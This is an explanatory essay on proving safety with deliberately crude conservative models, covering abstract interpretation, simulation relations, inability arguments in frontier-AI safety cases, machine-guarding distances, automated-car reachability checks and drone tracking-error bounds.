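# Bounding a complex AI system's behavior with deliberately crude conservative models

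## What a conservative model is and what it can prove

A conservative model of a system is a simplified description that allows everything the real system can do, and usually much more. Engineers use such models to prove that something will not happen, because anything that cannot happen in the model cannot happen in the real system either. Computer scientists call such a model an over-approximation. Since the 1970s they have used over-approximations to check programs and circuits with far too many states to examine one by one.

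The method appeals to people who assess artificial intelligence because nobody can examine the billions of numbers inside a large neural network and work out what it will do in every situation. With a conservative model, assessors can do without that knowledge if they can show that the system's behavior, however complicated, stays within a boundary that excludes the harm.

### Behaviors and bad events

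A behavior here means one complete history of a system, from its starting state through every state that follows. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat each run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and the program itself as the set of runs it can produce. If a program stops, they treat its last state as repeating forever. In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Patrick Cousot draws the runs as curves that trace the values of the program's variables over time. The curves must cover every input and environment the program might meet, including those its designers never had in mind. Cousot marks the erroneous states as a forbidden zone, and the program is safe if no curve enters it.

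For most programs nobody can compute the bundle. So the analyst covers it with a larger set that is easier to describe, such as a broad band that takes in all the curves. Write R for the set of real behaviors, M for the set of behaviors in the model, and B for the bad ones. The argument then takes three lines:

1. Every real behavior is also a behavior of the model: R ⊆ M.
2. No behavior of the model is bad: M ∩ B = ∅.
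3. Therefore no real behavior is bad: R ∩ B = ∅.

If M contains no bad behaviors, then R contains none either, because every behavior in R is also in M. M does not need to resemble R in any other way. For example, a model in which a car can turn on the spot is inaccurate, but it is still a good conservative model if it also includes everything that real cars do. Soundness is the guarantee that whatever the analyst proves safe in the model is safe in reality, and it depends only on R ⊆ M.

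Finding a bad behavior in M does not prove that the real system can behave that way. The simplification may have introduced it, and the model alone cannot show whether it did. Cousot calls a bad behavior that exists only in the model a false alarm. Specialists in model checking, the automatic and exhaustive search of a finite model, call it a spurious counterexample. A conservative model can therefore give only two answers, "safe" or "don't know", and the cruder the model, the more often the answer is "don't know". At the extreme, a model that permits every conceivable behavior is sound for any system but rules out no accidents.

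Mathematically, no program can answer every non-trivial question about every other program. Any automatic tool, however clever, must therefore run forever, miss errors, or raise false alarms on some programs (Cousot, 2008, *Abstract Interpretation*). Builders of conservative models choose to accept false alarms, which is often tolerable because engineers have built tools that raise very few on particular families of programs.

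### Claims that carry over and claims that do not

The three-line argument works for what computer scientists call safety properties. Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one that holds when some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing occurs at an identifiable point in the run and nothing afterwards can undo it. An example of a bad thing is two processes writing to the same record at the same moment. A liveness property, by contrast, requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. Many everyday requirements combine the two. "The program gives the right answer" means that it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it does stop (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

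A conservative model cannot prove that a system *can achieve* something. "The robot can reach the door" means that at least one of the robot's runs ends at the door, but such a run in the model may be one that the robot cannot perform. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, gives the general theorem that claims about all runs carry over from the model to the system, while claims that some run exists carry over only from the system to the model.

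Pulte, in *Hoare logic and Model checking*, a Cambridge lecture course, illustrates the failure with two drinks machines. After taking a coin, the good machine offers a choice of tea or coffee. The bad machine instead enters one of two hidden states, and serves only tea in one and only coffee in the other. The good machine can do anything the bad one can, so it is a conservative model of the bad one. An analyst with only this model could correctly prove that the bad machine never serves anything except tea or coffee, but would be wrong to conclude that coffee is always available after a coin, which is true only of the good machine.

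Liveness claims about all runs pass from model to system if the model covers the real runs in full, but the usual check for coverage can miss a system that freezes. The check asks whether the model can match each step of the system, and a frozen system takes no steps, so it can pass and still leave a request unanswered. Grumberg rules out freezing by assuming that every state has a successor. Cousot warns in a footnote that liveness properties are too often true of the model and false of the real system. Safety claims don't have this problem, because any violation shows up within a finite stretch of a run and freezing cannot create one.

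### Checking containment one step at a time

R ⊆ M is a statement about endless histories, often infinitely many of them, so nobody can check them one by one. The usual way to prove it is with a simulation relation, which *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) introduced for comparing two programs. The analyst pairs each state of the system with a state of the model and then checks three conditions. Paired states must agree on every fact the model tracks. Every starting state of the system must be paired with a starting state of the model. Whenever the system can step from one state to another, the model must be able to step from the first state's partner to a partner of the second.

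Pulte's lecture uses the example of a traffic light with four states, which the model merges into two. A British light, for instance, cycles through red, red-and-amber, green and amber, changing at every tick of a clock. The model could record only "stop" and "go", with plain red as stop and the other three states as go. The real light has four possible steps, and the model must have a matching step for each.

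| Step of the real light | Matching step in the model |
|---|---|
| red → red-and-amber | stop → go |
| red-and-amber → green | go → go |
| green → amber | go → go |
| amber → red | go → stop |

The model therefore has three arrows: stop to go, go to go, and go to stop. It has no arrow from stop to stop, so the light in the model never shows stop for two ticks in a row. This safety property also holds for the real light.

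The real light never shows go for four ticks in a row, since it leaves red for exactly three ticks. The model cannot prove this, because it merges the three go-states into one and can follow the arrow from go to go any number of times. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses almost the same example, a three-color light merged into "red" and "go", to show a spurious counterexample in which the model stays at go and never returns to red. The paper's remedy is refinement, which splits a merged state just far enough to remove the false alarm. The same loop also gives wrong answers about what the light can do. In the model, an operator could hold the light at go for as long as an ambulance needed, but the real light has no such setting.

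Four checks were enough to cover every history of the light, however long. Katoen's *Simulation Quotienting* (2009) explains why by induction on the length of the run. If the model has matched the system so far, the step condition ensures that it can match the next step too. The computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi attributes the technique's strength to the "locality of the checks", in a passage reproduced in decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025). Each check involves only one pair of states and the steps leading out of it.

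Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, give a rule for merging states that always yields a conservative model: a merged group can take any step that at least one of its states can take. Extra steps don't make the model unsound, so they can build a rough version of it directly from a program's text, without constructing the full system. One of the circuits they verified this way had more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

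A missing arrow can make the model prove something false. Suppose the analyst overlooks the step from amber back to red and leaves out the arrow from go to stop. The model now "proves" that a light that has shown go will never show stop again. The reasoning is valid but the conclusion is false, and examining the model alone won't reveal the mistake. Cousot (2008) makes the general point that a check can be sound on the model and unsound on the system. The designer of a traffic light or a circuit can compare the model against a full list of the system's steps, but no such list exists for a pedestrian, a drone in gusty air or a language model. Containment then has to be justified in another way, such as by physics, the architecture of the network, or measurement. Engineers call the containment relation conformance and have ways of testing for it.

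### Where the idea came from

In a handwritten 1970 memo, which decomposition.al found in an Oxford archive, Milner began by observing that programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed while still thinking of it in a more natural one. The real program therefore corresponds to an ideal program "that never got written". Milner wanted to make this correspondence explicit, so that a proof about the ideal program would count as a proof about the real one.

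In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a general theory of deliberately coarse descriptions, called abstract interpretation. The theory shows how to run a program on approximate values so that the results always cover the exact ones. The simplest version replaces each number with an interval between the smallest and largest values it could have. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program sets y to 20 − x and later divides by x + y. The interval for y runs from 10 to 20, so the interval for the sum runs from 10 to 30. Because that interval doesn't contain zero, the analysis has proved, without trying individual values of x, that the program never divides by zero.

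If the 20 is changed to a 10, the proof fails. Both intervals now run from 0 to 10, their sum runs from 0 to 20, and the analysis raises an alarm about a division by zero. The alarm is false, because x + y always equals 10. Intervals discard the link between x and y, which the proof needs here. Richer descriptions keep the link but take more computation. Cousot and Cousot (2014), in *Abstract Interpretation*, count model checking and the type checking of programs among the later uses of the theory.

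### Testing works from the inside

A test suite is an under-approximation of the system's behavior, because the runs a tester observes are only a subset of R. One bad run proves that the system can behave badly, but if every observed run is fine, an untried run could still be bad. O'Hearn (2020) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1976 verdict that testing can be effective at showing the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

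Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is slightly overstated. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by testing them all. That exception is of little use for a system that takes free text or acts in the physical world. Under-approximation is also useful in its own right. O'Hearn's incorrectness logic deliberately describes only final states that a program can actually reach, so any error among them is real. To show that a system *can* do something, the right evidence is a subset of its real behaviors, not a conservative model.

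### Capability claims

In nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries, proofs and test results of this kind usually feed into a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. It sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that following design rules did not make developers think through how their own systems might fail. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Critics of safety cases reply that a weak one is hard to tell from a good one and can give false assurance. "Safe enough"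 also allows some risk. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. A conservative model is meant to show that a failure will never happen, but people are seldom certain of its premises, and the safety case has to include the remaining doubt.

That same sketch rests on an inability argument, the claim that an AI system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer sets capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system stays below them. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must also explain why a system below the lines is safe to deploy. So an inability argument always has two premises, an upper bound on what the agent can do and a lower bound on what the harm requires. If the agent's ability is at most U, the harm needs at least L, and U is less than L, then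 the harm does not occur. This is the three-line argument again, with M as everything an agent of ability U could do, and B as the harmful outcomes, all of which take at least L.

A zoo that keeps a tiger behind a moat relies on the same two premises. The keepers need to know a distance that no tiger can jump and the width of the moat at its narrowest point. They can safely overestimate the tiger's jump and underestimate the moat's width, and they do not need to know how the tiger decides when to jump.

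The two premises are not equally easy to support. Watching the tiger jump three meters gives a lower bound on how far it can jump, but the argument needs an upper bound. A month in which the tiger never clears four meters is weaker evidence for that upper bound than it seems, because the tiger may not have been hungry. The bound on the moat can also fail without any change in the tiger, for example if a branch falls across the water.

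## People and drivers modelled as bodies with a top speed

Factories rely on the same two premises as the zoo to protect workers. A press or robot stands behind an invisible boundary, such as a curtain of light beams, and stops when anyone crosses it. To place the boundary, an engineer only needs to know how fast a person approaches and how long the machine takes to stop. The engineer does not have to model the mind of a worker who might reach in to free a jammed part, which nobody can do.

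### Keeping a worker away from a machine

The international standard for placing these safeguards is ISO 13855. For many years its basic formula was

S = K·T + C

where S is the minimum distance from the boundary to the danger, K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the time between the crossing and the machine becoming safe, and C is how far a hand or arm can get past the boundary before the sensor reacts. While the machine is stopping, the person can cover at most K·T, by any route and for any reason. C allows for the head start. If the danger is at least S away, the machine stops before the person gets there.

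Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, gives the usual values. K is 1,600 mm per second for a walking person and 2,000 mm per second for a hand. C depends on the smallest object the light curtain can detect. If that object is between 40 and 70 mm across, a whole arm might slip through, so C is 850 mm. For finer curtains, C is 8(d − 14), where d is the object's size in millimeters, so C is zero for a curtain that detects 14 mm objects.

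Suppose a machine stops 0.3 seconds after someone crosses a coarse curtain. The person can walk 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 mm in that time and C adds 850 mm, so the curtain must stand at least 1,330 mm from the danger. Almost two thirds of that distance allows for the person's reach. Few people walk up to a robot with an arm stretched out, but the model has to include anyone who does.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition, keeps this reasoning. It renames C as a reaching distance and adds a term, Z, for uncertainties such as a camera's error in locating a person. It also adds a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the new formula to a robot with a camera above it, again with a stop in 0.3 seconds. If the camera can reliably detect only objects of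 70 mm or more, the distance is 480 + 850 + 50 + 70 = 1,450 mm, where the last two terms allow for position error and the size of the object. With a camera that detects objects of 55 mm, the distance falls to 973 mm. That camera would detect the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand, 388 mm, can get through before the camera detects the person. The older rule allowed 850 mm in that case. The extra detail saves nearly half a meter of factory floor without modelling what the worker wants.

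The weak point is K. ISO calls its speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience", but 1,600 mm per second is a walking speed, and the standard leaves out running, jumping and falling. It also covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3,000 mm per second would cover 900 mm in 0.3 seconds, almost double what the formula allows. DGUV's research institute tested the speeds with twenty people, who each completed 40 cycles of an assembly task beside a virtual robot. The assumed walking and hand speeds held up, which supports K as a limit for people doing ordinary work. But the test under-approximates human behavior, and it didn't measure how fast someone moves after seeing a colleague in trouble.

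The same institute found another gap, unrelated to speed. The 2010 edition allowed the lower edge of the detection zone to be up to 300 mm above the floor, and 41 of 43 school pupils were able to crawl under a zone at that height. Only one could at 200 mm. For zones meant to detect a whole body, the new edition sets the limit at 200 mm and permits 300 mm only in industrial settings where a risk assessment supports it. A person crawling at 0.4 m/s is moving well below K but can still reach the robot, because the formula assumes that every route crosses the boundary.

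An overly cautious model can make a factory less safe, because oversized zones can cause frequent unwanted stops. DGUV warns that such stops give workers an incentive to tamper with the safeguard, and recommends fitting the zone as closely as possible to the danger.

### The gap behind another car

On a road, both vehicles are moving, so the safe distance between them depends on how both drivers brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance technology, and wanted a proof of safety because road testing would take too long. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and aimed for one per billion. At 30 miles an hour, testing for that rate takes about 30 billion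 miles, and it must be repeated after every change to the planning software.

Their simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. The rear car has no way of knowing what the driver in front will do, so the rule assumes the worst within fixed limits. The front car suddenly brakes at the highest rate allowed, b_max, and from speed v_f it stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at rate a until then. Starting from speed v_r, it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² before it begins to brake, by which time its speed is v_r + aρ. Then it brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the rule permits. The safe distance is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

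d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough. In this worst case, once the cars are at equal speed the front car always slows at least as quickly as the rear one, so the gap keeps shrinking or stays the same until both have stopped. It is therefore smallest either at the very beginning or at the very end.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking by the front car of 8 m/s², the result depends heavily on how hard the rear car can brake.

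| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 21.5 m | 21.5 m |
| Speed when braking begins | 23 m/s | 23 m/s |
| Braking distance | 66.1 m | 33.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Safe gap | 62.6 m | 29.6 m |

Assuming weaker brakes more than doubles the gap. If every car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,100 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 2,100 with the shorter one. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 8 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need another 33 m of gap in the worst case.

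Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of limits as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They treat soundness as a matter of degree, which depends on how rarely real drivers break the assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. Raising b_max makes that rarer but lengthens the gap. With no upper limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the cautious gap in the example grows from 63 m to 88 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits.

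A safe gap can later become too small. When it does, RSS requires the rear car to start braking at b_min or harder within the response time, and to continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car stays within its braking limit and doesn't reverse. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the result again with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. While the gap is safe, their model lets each car choose any acceleration within its limits, so the proof covers any driver or program that obeys those limits, including a neural network that nobody understands.

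### Everywhere a road user could be

At a junction, an oncoming car may turn while a cyclist pulls out and a pedestrian crosses. RSS handles such scenes with further distance formulas. Matthias Althoff, a computer scientist now at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), has developed a more general method in which the car computes the reachable set of every other road user as it drives. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) already used the method's central test, which counts the car as safe if the space it will occupy never overlaps the space anyone else could occupy at the same moment. They tried it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

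*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes the later version, in which each road user is a body that can accelerate in any way up to some limit. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s, can gain or lose at most 4 m/s each second, never reverses and has a top speed of 15 m/s. After one second it must be between 8 and 12 m further along the road. After three seconds it could be anywhere between 12.5 m, where it would have stopped, and 42 m. After six seconds it could be as far as 87 m along. The model is conservative because real cars move less freely than this, and the simple motion makes it quick to compute. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release on the work, the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

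Pek then removes movements that traffic law forbids, using rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. Vehicles in the model stay on the road and change lanes only into lanes going the same way, and pedestrians cross roughly at right angles. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) also accounts for road users the car cannot see. It places an imaginary road user at each relevant edge of the car's view and predicts where that road user could go.

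The sets grow so fast that they would soon block any long journey. An ordinary planner chooses a comfortable path about ten seconds long, based on what others will probably do, and over ten seconds that path will often run into somebody's reachable set. Pek therefore keeps only the first part of the path and attaches an emergency maneuver to it, such as braking to a halt, which must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car checks that this combined path stays clear of every reachable set. If it does, the car drives the first part and meanwhile looks for a new emergency maneuver further on. If it can't find one, it carries out the last one it checked, which already allowed for everything the others could legally do. (Engineers can bound a car's own deviation from its path with reachable sets as well.)

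A gentle emergency stop is more comfortable for passengers but takes longer than a harsh one, so the car has to predict further ahead. The sets of positions that other road users could reach then grow larger and leave the car less room. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) concludes that fallbacks that are too comfortable will probably make the car drive too cautiously.

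Pek reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series, some of them with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. In all the scenarios, on the road and in simulation, the car made only motions that had passed the check, even when the planner ignored other road users. Koschi tested the prediction with pedestrians on a fenced track and ran it on public roads in Germany. TUM also describes simulations built from traffic recorded in Munich, in which the software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. The arithmetic behind RSS shows that a hundred tests are far too few to establish an accident rate. They are better evidence that the calculation is fast enough for a real car and that the car remains usable. The safety claim depends on the reachable sets containing what other people actually do.

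Because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works, it also works with planners that nobody can verify. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the check to a language model that makes the driving decisions. The guarantee against collisions holds however bad those decisions are, as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules and the motion models are right.

### When people break the limits

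People don't always keep to the rules. Drivers speed and drift across the center line. Koschi explains why an automated car can't allow for everything that is physically possible. An oncoming car could always swerve, so the automated car could never safely pass one on a two-lane road, and any pedestrian on the sidewalk might leap in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot escape if the surrounding drivers decide to hit it, so a car that had to avoid such positions could not go on the road at all.

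They and Koschi reply that the limits should cover behavior a careful driver could reasonably foresee. Koschi's model includes emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes, because the rules of the road permit them, but excludes driving at 120 km/h through a town. Since slight speeding is common, Pek multiplies the legal limit by an adjustable factor. RSS's example assumes that a pedestrian standing on a residential road accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then slows at the same rate, so the car must keep half a meter away. Usain Bolt's estimated acceleration is 3.09 m/s², and a pedestrian who accelerated that fast would cover almost a meter.

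This makes automated driving possible, but it also weakens the claim from ruling out all collisions to ruling out those the automated car causes. If a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out too late for the car to stop and is injured, the car is not responsible under RSS. Pek argues that after any crash the proof would show that someone else had broken the rules. That would help in court, but most passengers would take "provably safe" to mean more than that.

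Koschi narrows the gap by loosening the limits for anyone seen to break them. If a driver is speeding, the car stops applying the speed limit when it predicts that driver's motion. This works when the violation comes early enough for the car to respond. If two cars are approaching each other at 20 m/s each and one swerves when they are 20 m apart, they will meet in half a second, so updating the model won't help much.

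I think the reply successfully answers the demand for limits that nobody could ever exceed, since a car built to meet that demand could not drive. But the safety case then also needs to establish how often people exceed the limits the engineers chose, which can only be determined from records of real behavior.

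## Tracking-error bounds for a drone that plans with a simpler model

No vehicle follows its planned path exactly, so an automated vehicle has to allow for its own errors as well as for other people. A drone flying among trees it has never seen needs a new path several times a second. Planning with a full model of the drone's flight takes too long, so the software usually plans with a much simpler model, such as a point that moves at a fixed speed and can turn on the spot. The drone then follows the point, but it overshoots corners and drifts in the wind, so a path that is clear for the point may still take the drone into a tree.

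A drone can stray from the path it planned with a simpler model, so engineers often add a margin of their own choosing around every obstacle. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how to calculate a margin that is provably wide enough. This margin is a tracking-error bound, the largest possible distance between the drone and the moving point it follows. A bubble around the point whose radius is this bound is a conservative model of the drone. The drone is always inside the bubble, so if the bubble stays clear of obstacles, the drone does too. The point alone is not a conservative model, because the drone can swing wide where the point turns sharply.

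### The two models

In Herbert and colleagues' main example, the planning model is a point with three coordinates that can move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and reverse instantly. The tracking model describes a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using ten numbers: three for position, three for velocity, two for how far the drone leans (pitch and roll) and two for how fast the lean is changing. A quadrotor moves sideways by leaning, so that its rotors push it sideways as well as up. At a lean of θ, it accelerates sideways at g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The controller can command a lean of up to 10 degrees, and wind can add up to 0.1 m/s to the drone's motion along each axis. The planning model leaves out wind because its point is not a physical object.

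Subtracting the point's position from the drone's gives the relative state, which describes the drone as seen from the point. Along one axis, with x as the gap, v as the drone's velocity, b as the point's velocity and d as the wind, the equations are

rate of change of x = v − b + d

rate of change of v = g tan θ

Two more equations describe how the lean responds to the controller. None of the equations depends on where the drone or the trees are, so engineers can solve the problem once, before the flight, and use the answer in any surroundings.

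### A game against the planner and the wind

The planner's path and the wind can't be known in advance, so Herbert and colleagues treat both as opponents in a pursuit game. The drone's controller tries to stay close to the point, while the point's motion and the wind are chosen to drive the two as far apart as possible. Real planners don't choose paths this way, but a bound that holds in this worst case holds for every planner with the same speed limit.

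The score at each moment is the distance ℓ(r) between drone and point, where r is the relative state. The result of the whole game is the value function:

V(r, T) = sup (over planner and wind) inf (over drone control) max (over 0 ≤ t ≤ T) ℓ(r(t))

Read from right to left, the formula takes the largest distance reached during the game, minimizes it over the drone's choices, and then maximizes it over those of the planner and wind. The planner's and wind's choices can depend on the drone's current action but not on its future ones. A longer game can raise V but never lower it. If the drone is agile enough, V eventually levels off at a limit, V∞, which gives the greatest distance that could ever open from each starting state. The lowest value of V∞ over all starting states is the smallest bound that the drone can guarantee.

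Calculating V in this way is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of equation involved. The usual method lays a grid over the relative states and works backward in small time steps. At each grid point, it takes the larger of the current distance and the value of the next state, assuming the best chase and the worst-case escape. The slope of V also gives a safety controller, which in any state issues the command that lowers V fastest against the worst the opponents can do.

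A grid with 41 points on each of ten axes would have more than 10¹⁶ points. Herbert and colleagues avoided this by splitting the problem into two four-dimensional parts and a two-dimensional one. They could do so because, in their model, motion along one horizontal axis doesn't affect the other or the height. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, report that four-dimensional parts of this kind took about 12 hours to compute on a laptop.

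### Why the drone stays inside the bubble

Take all the relative states in which V∞ is at most some number c. A drone that starts in this set and uses the safety controller never leaves it. V∞ is the largest distance over the whole future. After a few seconds some of that future has passed, and the largest distance over what remains cannot be greater than the largest over the whole. So V∞ cannot have risen:

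V∞(r now) ≥ V∞(r later) ≥ ℓ(r later)

The last step holds because the largest distance from any moment onward is at least the distance at that moment. If the planner or the wind doesn't act in the worst way for the drone, the drone tracks at least as well. Setting c to the lowest value of V∞ gives the smallest bubble. The drone needs the safety controller only at the edge of this set and can use any controller inside it.

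Sometimes V never levels off, because the drone cannot keep up with the point forever. Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for that case, using a bubble that grows by a known amount over time. They applied it to a quadrotor following a point that accelerates. The bound started at 1.11 m and widened over 15 seconds, but the software replanned every 0.8 seconds, so it could use the smaller, early values. The simulated flight took 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds when a single bound covered the whole period.

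### In flight

Once the tables are ready, the software repeats a short loop.

1. The sensors detect any obstacles within range.
2. The software enlarges each obstacle by the tracking-error bound.
3. The planner finds a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles.
4. The software compares the drone with the point. If the drone is at the edge of the bound, the safety controller takes over. Otherwise another controller can fly it, such as one that saves fuel.
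5. The drone flies for a fraction of a second, and the loop starts again.

The sensors' range must be at least twice the tracking-error bound plus the longest step the planner can take. This is because the drone may be a full bound away from the point it is tracking, and the obstacle has to be another full bound beyond that.

For the ten-dimensional quadrotor, Herbert and colleagues calculated a tracking-error bound of 0.81 m in each direction along each axis. They then simulated a 24 m flight past obstacles that the drone could detect only within 2 m. Each round of planning took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and a new command was due every 100 milliseconds. The drone stayed inside its bubble, which never touched an obstacle. The simulation used the same equations as the proof, so it is good evidence that the calculation and the code are right, but it can't show that a physical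 drone flies like the model. The planner won't route the drone through gaps narrower than 1.62 m, although the drone would usually get through them.

### A bound worked out by hand

A simpler case, with motion along one axis, shows where such a number comes from. It assumes the drone can accelerate at any rate up to a in either direction with no delay. It also counts the wind as part of the target's motion, so the target can move away at any speed up to w.

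Suppose the target has been moving right at w for a long time, and the drone has settled behind it at the same speed. The target suddenly reverses. The drone has to change its velocity by 2w, which takes 2w/a seconds. Over that time the speed at which the two move apart falls steadily from 2w to zero, so it averages w. The drone's position relative to the target therefore shifts by

w × 2w/a = 2w²/a

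At best, the drone splits this shift evenly, trailing by w²/a before the reversal and ending up w²/a on the other side after it, so no tracking-error bound below w²/a can hold.

The drone can also always keep to w²/a. Let x be the drone's position minus the target's, and v the drone's velocity. If the target flees left at full speed, x grows by (v + w)²/2a before the drone matches it. The drone is therefore safe on that side as long as x + (v + w)²/2a is no more than w²/a. When the two are equal, the drone accelerates left as hard as it can. If the target's velocity is b, the left side then changes at the rate

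(v − b) − (v + w) = −(b + w)

which is never positive, because b is never below −w. The same argument works in mirror image on the other side. The two conditions enclose a region between two parabolas, whose width at speed v is (w² − v²)/a, so they never conflict while the drone's speed is at most w. Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *Planning, Fast and Slow*, plot the same kind of region for a drone of this type alongside the one from a grid calculation.

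For the quadrotor, w is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 m/s and a is 9.81 × tan 10° = 1.73 m/s². The bound is 0.36/1.73, or about 0.21 m.

### Leaving out the lean

That is only about a quarter of the 0.81 m that Herbert and colleagues found, and would let the drone through much narrower gaps. But it is wrong for their drone, because the hand calculation assumes that the drone can lean instantly. In the ten-dimensional model, the drone takes about 0.6 seconds to reach half the lean the controller commands. Repeating the calculation for the same reversal with this delay gives very different numbers.

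| | Drone leans instantly | Drone leans with the model's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match the reversed target | 0.69 s | 1.40 s |
| Shift relative to the target | 0.42 m | 1.10 m |
| Smallest bound that could hold | 0.21 m | at least 0.55 m |

So a drone with the delay cannot stay within 0.21 m of the point, however good its controller is. A planner that left 0.21 m around a tree could steer the drone into the trunk, despite a valid proof that this would never happen. As with the missing arrow in the traffic light, the model leaves out something the real system does. A target can also time its reversals for moments when the drone is already leaning the wrong way, which helps explain why the full calculation gives more than 0.55 m.

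Modeling other road users as freer than they are only makes an automated car more cautious, but giving the drone's own controller extra freedom makes the error bound less cautious, because the modeled drone then corrects its errors faster than the real one can. Engineers can simplify the point that the drone follows as much as they like, since the bound allows for the difference, but any simplification of the drone has to make it worse at following that point.

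Errors that make the bubble too large only waste space. Chen and colleagues repeated the quadrotor example, letting the drone lean up to 20 degrees, and report a bound of about 0.9 m. But their value function measures squared distance and its minimum is 0.3, which corresponds to about 0.55 m. If 0.55 m is correct, 0.9 m is still a sound bound.

### Sum-of-squares and contraction methods

Solving the game on a grid gives nearly the smallest possible bubble but becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions, unless the problem splits into parts. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, accept a bubble that may be larger than necessary. They search for a polynomial V and a polynomial controller that make V fall everywhere on the bubble's boundary, V = 1, whatever the planner does. Schweidel, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-by-Design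 Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, give a short proof that this keeps the error inside the bubble. To get out, the error would have to cross the boundary, and V could not be falling at that moment.

The remaining difficulty is checking that an expression keeps the right sign at infinitely many points. Sum-of-squares programming does this by rewriting the expression as a sum of squares, which is never negative. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. Computers can search for such rewritings efficiently, but some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares, so the search can fail even when a bound exists.

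Singh and colleagues compared the grid and polynomial methods on a five-dimensional car model tracking a three-dimensional one. The grid method took about 25 hours and the polynomial method took 5 minutes, but the grid's bound was tighter by about 0.2 m. On a four-dimensional car model, the grid method took 5 minutes and gave a bound of 0.1 m, compared with 0.3 m for the polynomial method. The polynomial method is more useful for large problems. For an eight-dimensional airplane model whose equations do not split into parts, it produced a bound in under two hours, though the bound was as much as 5.6 m in one direction. The method also needs polynomial equations, so Singh and colleagues replaced sines and cosines with approximations that are accurate only over a limited range of angles. They had to add a condition to keep the airplane within that range, and a strict proof must also allow for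 the approximation error.

If the bubble is too large for the space available, the designer can slow the planner down. The procedure from Schweidel and colleagues does this by tightening the planner's limits and recalculating the bound until the point and its bubble fit.

In contraction methods, the designer instead looks for a controller that makes neighboring paths converge at a guaranteed rate, so wind can push the drone off its planned path only until the controller's correction balances it. For example, if the wind pushes at 0.1 m/s and the controller closes the gap at half its current size per second, the gap can't grow past 0.2 m. This also works with any planner, but Singh and colleagues point out that the planned path has to be one the drone could fly according to the full model. Finding such paths is slow, and planning with a point was meant to avoid that work.

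### Switching between fast and slow planners

In the hand calculation the bound grows with the square of w, so slowing the point from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s, which halves w, cuts the bound to a quarter. A drone with a single bound must therefore either cross open ground slowly or stay out of narrow gaps. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the drone several planners with different speeds and bounds. The software tries the fastest planner first and uses a slower one where the larger bubble doesn't fit.

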